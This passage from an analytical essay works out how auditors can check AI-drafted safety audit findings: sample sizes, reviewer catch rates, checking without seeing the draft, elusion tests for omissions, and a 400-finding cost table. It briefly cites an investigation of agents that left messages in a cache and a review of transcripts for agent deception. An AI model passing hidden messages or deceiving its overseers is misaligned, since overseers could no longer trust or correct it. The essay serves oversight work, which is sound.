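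Disclosure takes the least work, and it doesn't commit a young field to untested numbers. Readers can be more cautious about a conclusion if they know that a model read most of the evidence. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR described its reliance on AI analysts at length. However, nobody seems to have argued in print that disclosure is enough for a safety audit.

Naito rejects the general claim that disclosing AI use is enough, because institutions can't verify such disclosures at scale. He has in mind places like patent offices, where anyone can submit documents. An audit body could verify its own staff's disclosures by logging who opened which file and when. The bigger problem is that a reader who learns that a model drafted 400 findings still doesn't know which are wrong.

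### How many findings to check

Suppose a share *p* of the findings is wrong. If an auditor redoes *n* findings chosen at random and recognises every error, the chance that she meets none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

She needs to redo 59 findings if 5 percent are wrong, and 299 if 1 percent are wrong. The formula assumes a very large number of findings, so a small audit needs a smaller sample. With 400 findings, she would need to redo 55 if 20 were wrong and 211 if four were.

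By the same arithmetic, Lijo calculates that it takes 352 checked drafts with no errors to show that a model's error rate is below about 0.85 percent.

Small samples give much weaker evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues had a second model check the data extracted from 30 papers in their meta-analysis, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. If each paper counts as one item and the second model would have detected any error, this result rules out only error rates above about 10 percent.

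The auditor also has to recognise an error when she sees it. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, notes that auditors can check every item and still miss a misstatement. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors (29 percent) in the first paper and no more than 3.0 in either of the others. The study did not involve AI, but the reviewers' task was similar to checking a draft.

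If a checker catches 30 percent of errors, an error rate of 5 percent looks like 1.5 percent, so the sample has to be more than three times as large as it would be for a checker who catches every error.

| Share of findings that are wrong | Checker notices every error | Notices 90% | Notices 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 66 | 199 |
| 1% | 299 | 332 | 998 |

This favours giving the checker the evidence and hiding the draft until she has reached her own answer. Suppose she then compares the two and finds 90 percent of the draft's errors. She needs to check 66 findings, while someone who reads the draft first and notices 30 percent needs to check 199. Working unaided is therefore faster overall if each finding takes less than about three times as long. The 90 percent is an assumption, but the difference could be large. In the experiment with pictures of meals, people without AI were right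 about six times as often on the misleading items as people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately.

Hiding the draft also makes a clean result more informative. If a checker who notices 30 percent of errors sees none in 59 findings, the true error rate could still be about 16 percent. In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that an estimate of how much legal evidence a search has found means little unless the people who validate it judge the documents independently.

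### Why one sample isn't enough

Williams notes that nothing in an AI-written legal document points to what it leaves out. The same is true of an audit draft, so reviewers cannot find omissions by checking its findings, however many they sample. They also need to sample the evidence.

Financial auditors already work in both directions. According to ACCA, a professional body for accountants, an auditor can test whether recorded sales are genuine by picking entries in the sales ledger and tracing them back to invoices and orders. To check for missing sales, the auditor starts with customer orders and traces them forward to the ledger.

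A coordinator could pick findings at random from the AI's draft and have the auditor answer the same questions from the folder, without seeing the draft. This tests whether the draft's claims are true.

To look for omissions, the coordinator picks files at random from the whole folder, including files the draft doesn't cite. The auditor notes anything in them that belongs in the audit before checking whether the draft includes it. The same formula applies, with *p* as the share of files containing something important that the draft leaves out. If that share is one in a hundred, she has to read 299 files for a 95 percent chance of reading at least one such file.

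METR and Redwood used this evidence-first approach to check whether their data was complete, for instance by tracing 100 random messages back to the transcripts. The cache where the agents left messages held about 20 million entries, but the investigators limited their analysis to the 1.2 million that began with the agents' usual marker. With an OpenAI researcher, they also examined the other 18.8 million and confirmed that these did not look like intentional messages. Neither check shows whether the report itself left out something important, but auditors could test a draft in a similar way.

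A random sample is a poor way to find a single decisive fact. If only one of 1,000 files records that the monitor was off for nine days, a sample of 299 has a 30 percent chance of including it. Auditors should always open the files most likely to contain bad news, such as incident notes and failed tests, and use the random sample to look for problems they didn't anticipate. No sample will reveal that the developer never ran a test, so the auditor also needs to list the evidence she expects before she opens the folder.

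### Does finding omissions mean redoing the work?

Williams makes the stronger claim that "the only way to find" an omission "is to redo the work". Taken literally, this goes too far. He himself contrasts AI-written documents with searches of a fixed set of legal documents, where lawyers can measure what share of the relevant documents they found.

One method is an elusion test, in which lawyers redo only a small part of the work by reading a random sample of the documents that a keyword search set aside. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, a law firm's commentary, describes a court that accepted this as a reasonable way to estimate what the search had missed.

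Reviewers can sometimes check work without redoing any of it. *Randomly auditing research labs* cites a project that compared 67 published medical trials with their protocols, which state in advance what a trial will measure. In 58 of the trials, the reported outcomes differed from the planned ones, and finding this did not require repeating any trial. A safety auditor could similarly compare a draft with the developer's list of planned tests.

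ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that elusion tests can also make a search look more complete than it was. Suppose a draft cites 100 files out of 10,000, all 100 matter, and a sample of the other 9,900 suggests that only 1 percent of those matter. That low rate still means that the draft missed about 99 important files and cited only about half of all the important ones. If only 60 of the cited files matter, the share falls to about 38 percent. ACEDS therefore recommends sampling the selected documents as well as the ones set aside.

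Williams's claim does hold for one important kind of omission, where the problem shows only when documents are read together. An elusion test works when someone can tell from a single document whether it matters. But suppose one log shows that a monitor was off from 3 to 12 May, and another shows that agents were working that week. Neither is alarming alone, so an auditor who reads random files could easily see one and not notice a problem. To find the problem, she has to ask whether any agents ran while the monitor was off, which amounts to redoing the work of finding problems.

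### Evidence too large for people to read

Unaided work can still be useful when people can't read all the evidence, as in the METR and Redwood investigation. Reading a sample solves part of the problem, because the number of files needed depends on how common the errors are, and hardly at all on the size of a large folder. A sample of 299 is about as informative for 10 million files as for 10,000.

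But the files can be very long. If each transcript is as long as seven or eight novels, someone who reads a novel a day would need more than a year to read 59 transcripts. Sampling short passages would often not help, because they make little sense out of context.

Naito calculates that if the review workload grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point at which they fall behind by only 2.6 years. A rule that auditors redo everything would therefore soon require more work than the staff could do, a problem that a sample of fixed size would avoid. Giving reviewers less time per item is also risky. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

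When people can't read even a useful sample of the transcripts, the auditors should make a narrower claim. They could report that a model found few signs of deception in 1,300 transcripts, and how many planted examples the same model detected. They should not present "the agents rarely tried to deceive anyone" as their own conclusion.

### Models that judge better than people

If models come to judge evidence more accurately than auditors, unaided work could make audits worse. Medicine already shows signs of this. *One note in three* (2026), which examines AI-written medical notes, cites a vendor's study in which clinicians working alone found errors in 6.2 percent of cases, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4 percent.

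Some of that gap may be false alarms. In the main work of *One note in three*, which used models to find errors, people confirmed 20 of 21 errors in one sample and then 12 of 12 in another. This suggests false alarms were rare there, but the paper acknowledges that the people may simply have gone along with the models' flags.

To show that models judge better than people, researchers need correct answers that don't come from a model. They can get some by planting errors and some by having careful people work unaided on a sample. An audit body that abolished unaided work would lose the second source, and might not notice if its next model was worse.

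Naito replies that people would have to verify an AI verifier too, because it can make mistakes. That argument applies equally to human reviewers, so it doesn't count against AI verifiers in particular. His point about volume is stronger. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals still rise by 50%. The same could happen if AI drafts let a small team audit three times as many AI systems.

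As long as the models' accuracy is unknown, checking too much is probably a less serious mistake than checking too little. In Lijo's model, if finding an error takes an hour on average, someone who thinks an AI is ten times more reliable than it is can lose 6.7 hours per draft, while someone who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses 1.4 hours.

If models do well on repeated tests with similar evidence, audits could require less unaided work. Auditors would still need to do enough to test new models and stay in practice. Stein recommends doing selected reviews without AI on a fixed schedule so that staff keep their skills.

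### An audit with 400 findings

To compare the rules, suppose a model drafts 400 findings, 20 of which are wrong. Forty of the findings could change the verdict, including two of the wrong ones. An auditor who checks findings with the draft in view takes an hour per finding and catches 30 percent of the errors. An auditor who works unaided and then compares her answers with the draft takes four hours per finding and catches 90 percent. Neither auditor adds new errors. These figures are invented, although the 30 percent is close to what Schroter and colleagues measured.

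Suppose the rule based on a measured catch rate requires auditors to catch half of 30 planted errors. In Lijo's model, an auditor who catches 30 percent of errors with one hour per finding catches 51 percent with two, so auditors spend two hours on each finding. Each planted error also takes an hour to prepare and two hours to review. Under the other rules, auditors spend an hour with the draft in view checking each finding that they don't redo unaided.

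| Rule | Hours | Wrong findings left | Of these, could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | 400 | 14.0 | 1.4 |
| Unaided work on the 40 findings that could change the verdict | 520 | 12.8 | 0.2 |
| Unaided work on 66 random findings | 598 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Catch at least half of the planted errors | 890 | 9.8 | 1.0 |
| Unaided work on all 400 findings | 1,600 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

In this example, auditors need about 100 extra hours of unaided work to remove one error, whichever findings they redo, but their choice of findings determines which errors they remove. Stein's rule adds only 120 hours and removes most of the errors that could change the verdict, provided somebody has correctly identified the 40 findings.

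The random sample looks less useful by comparison, but it also lets the auditors estimate what share of all the findings are wrong. They should find about three wrong ones among the 66, which suggests that the share is between about 2 and 13 percent. They could then decide to redo more of the findings, or look for others with the same kind of mistake.

The table doesn't cover what the draft omits. Auditors who redid all 400 findings would discover some missing facts relevant to those findings, but not a problem that needed its own finding, because they would be answering only the 400 questions set by the draft. Suppose the folder contains 1,000 files, and ten of them each hold something important that the draft omits. An auditor who read 299 random files at 20 minutes each would spend about 100 hours and find about three of the ten.

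An audit body could combine these methods. Auditors could redo the 40 important findings and 66 random ones from the other 360, check the rest with the draft in view, and read the 299 files. This would take about 818 hours, roughly half as long as redoing everything. On average, they would leave about 11 wrong findings uncorrected, 0.2 of which could change the verdict, and seven omissions. They could reduce these numbers by following up on what they found in the samples.

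These results depend heavily on the 30 percent catch rate. If auditors caught 80 percent of errors with the draft in view, the disclosure rule would leave only four wrong findings. Online workers caught about that share when emissions tables contained wrong digits. Redoing everything would then remove two more wrong findings, but each would take 600 hours to remove, compared with 100 at the 30 percent rate. An audit body would therefore have to measure its own reviewers' catch rate before it could tell how much unaided work was worth the time.
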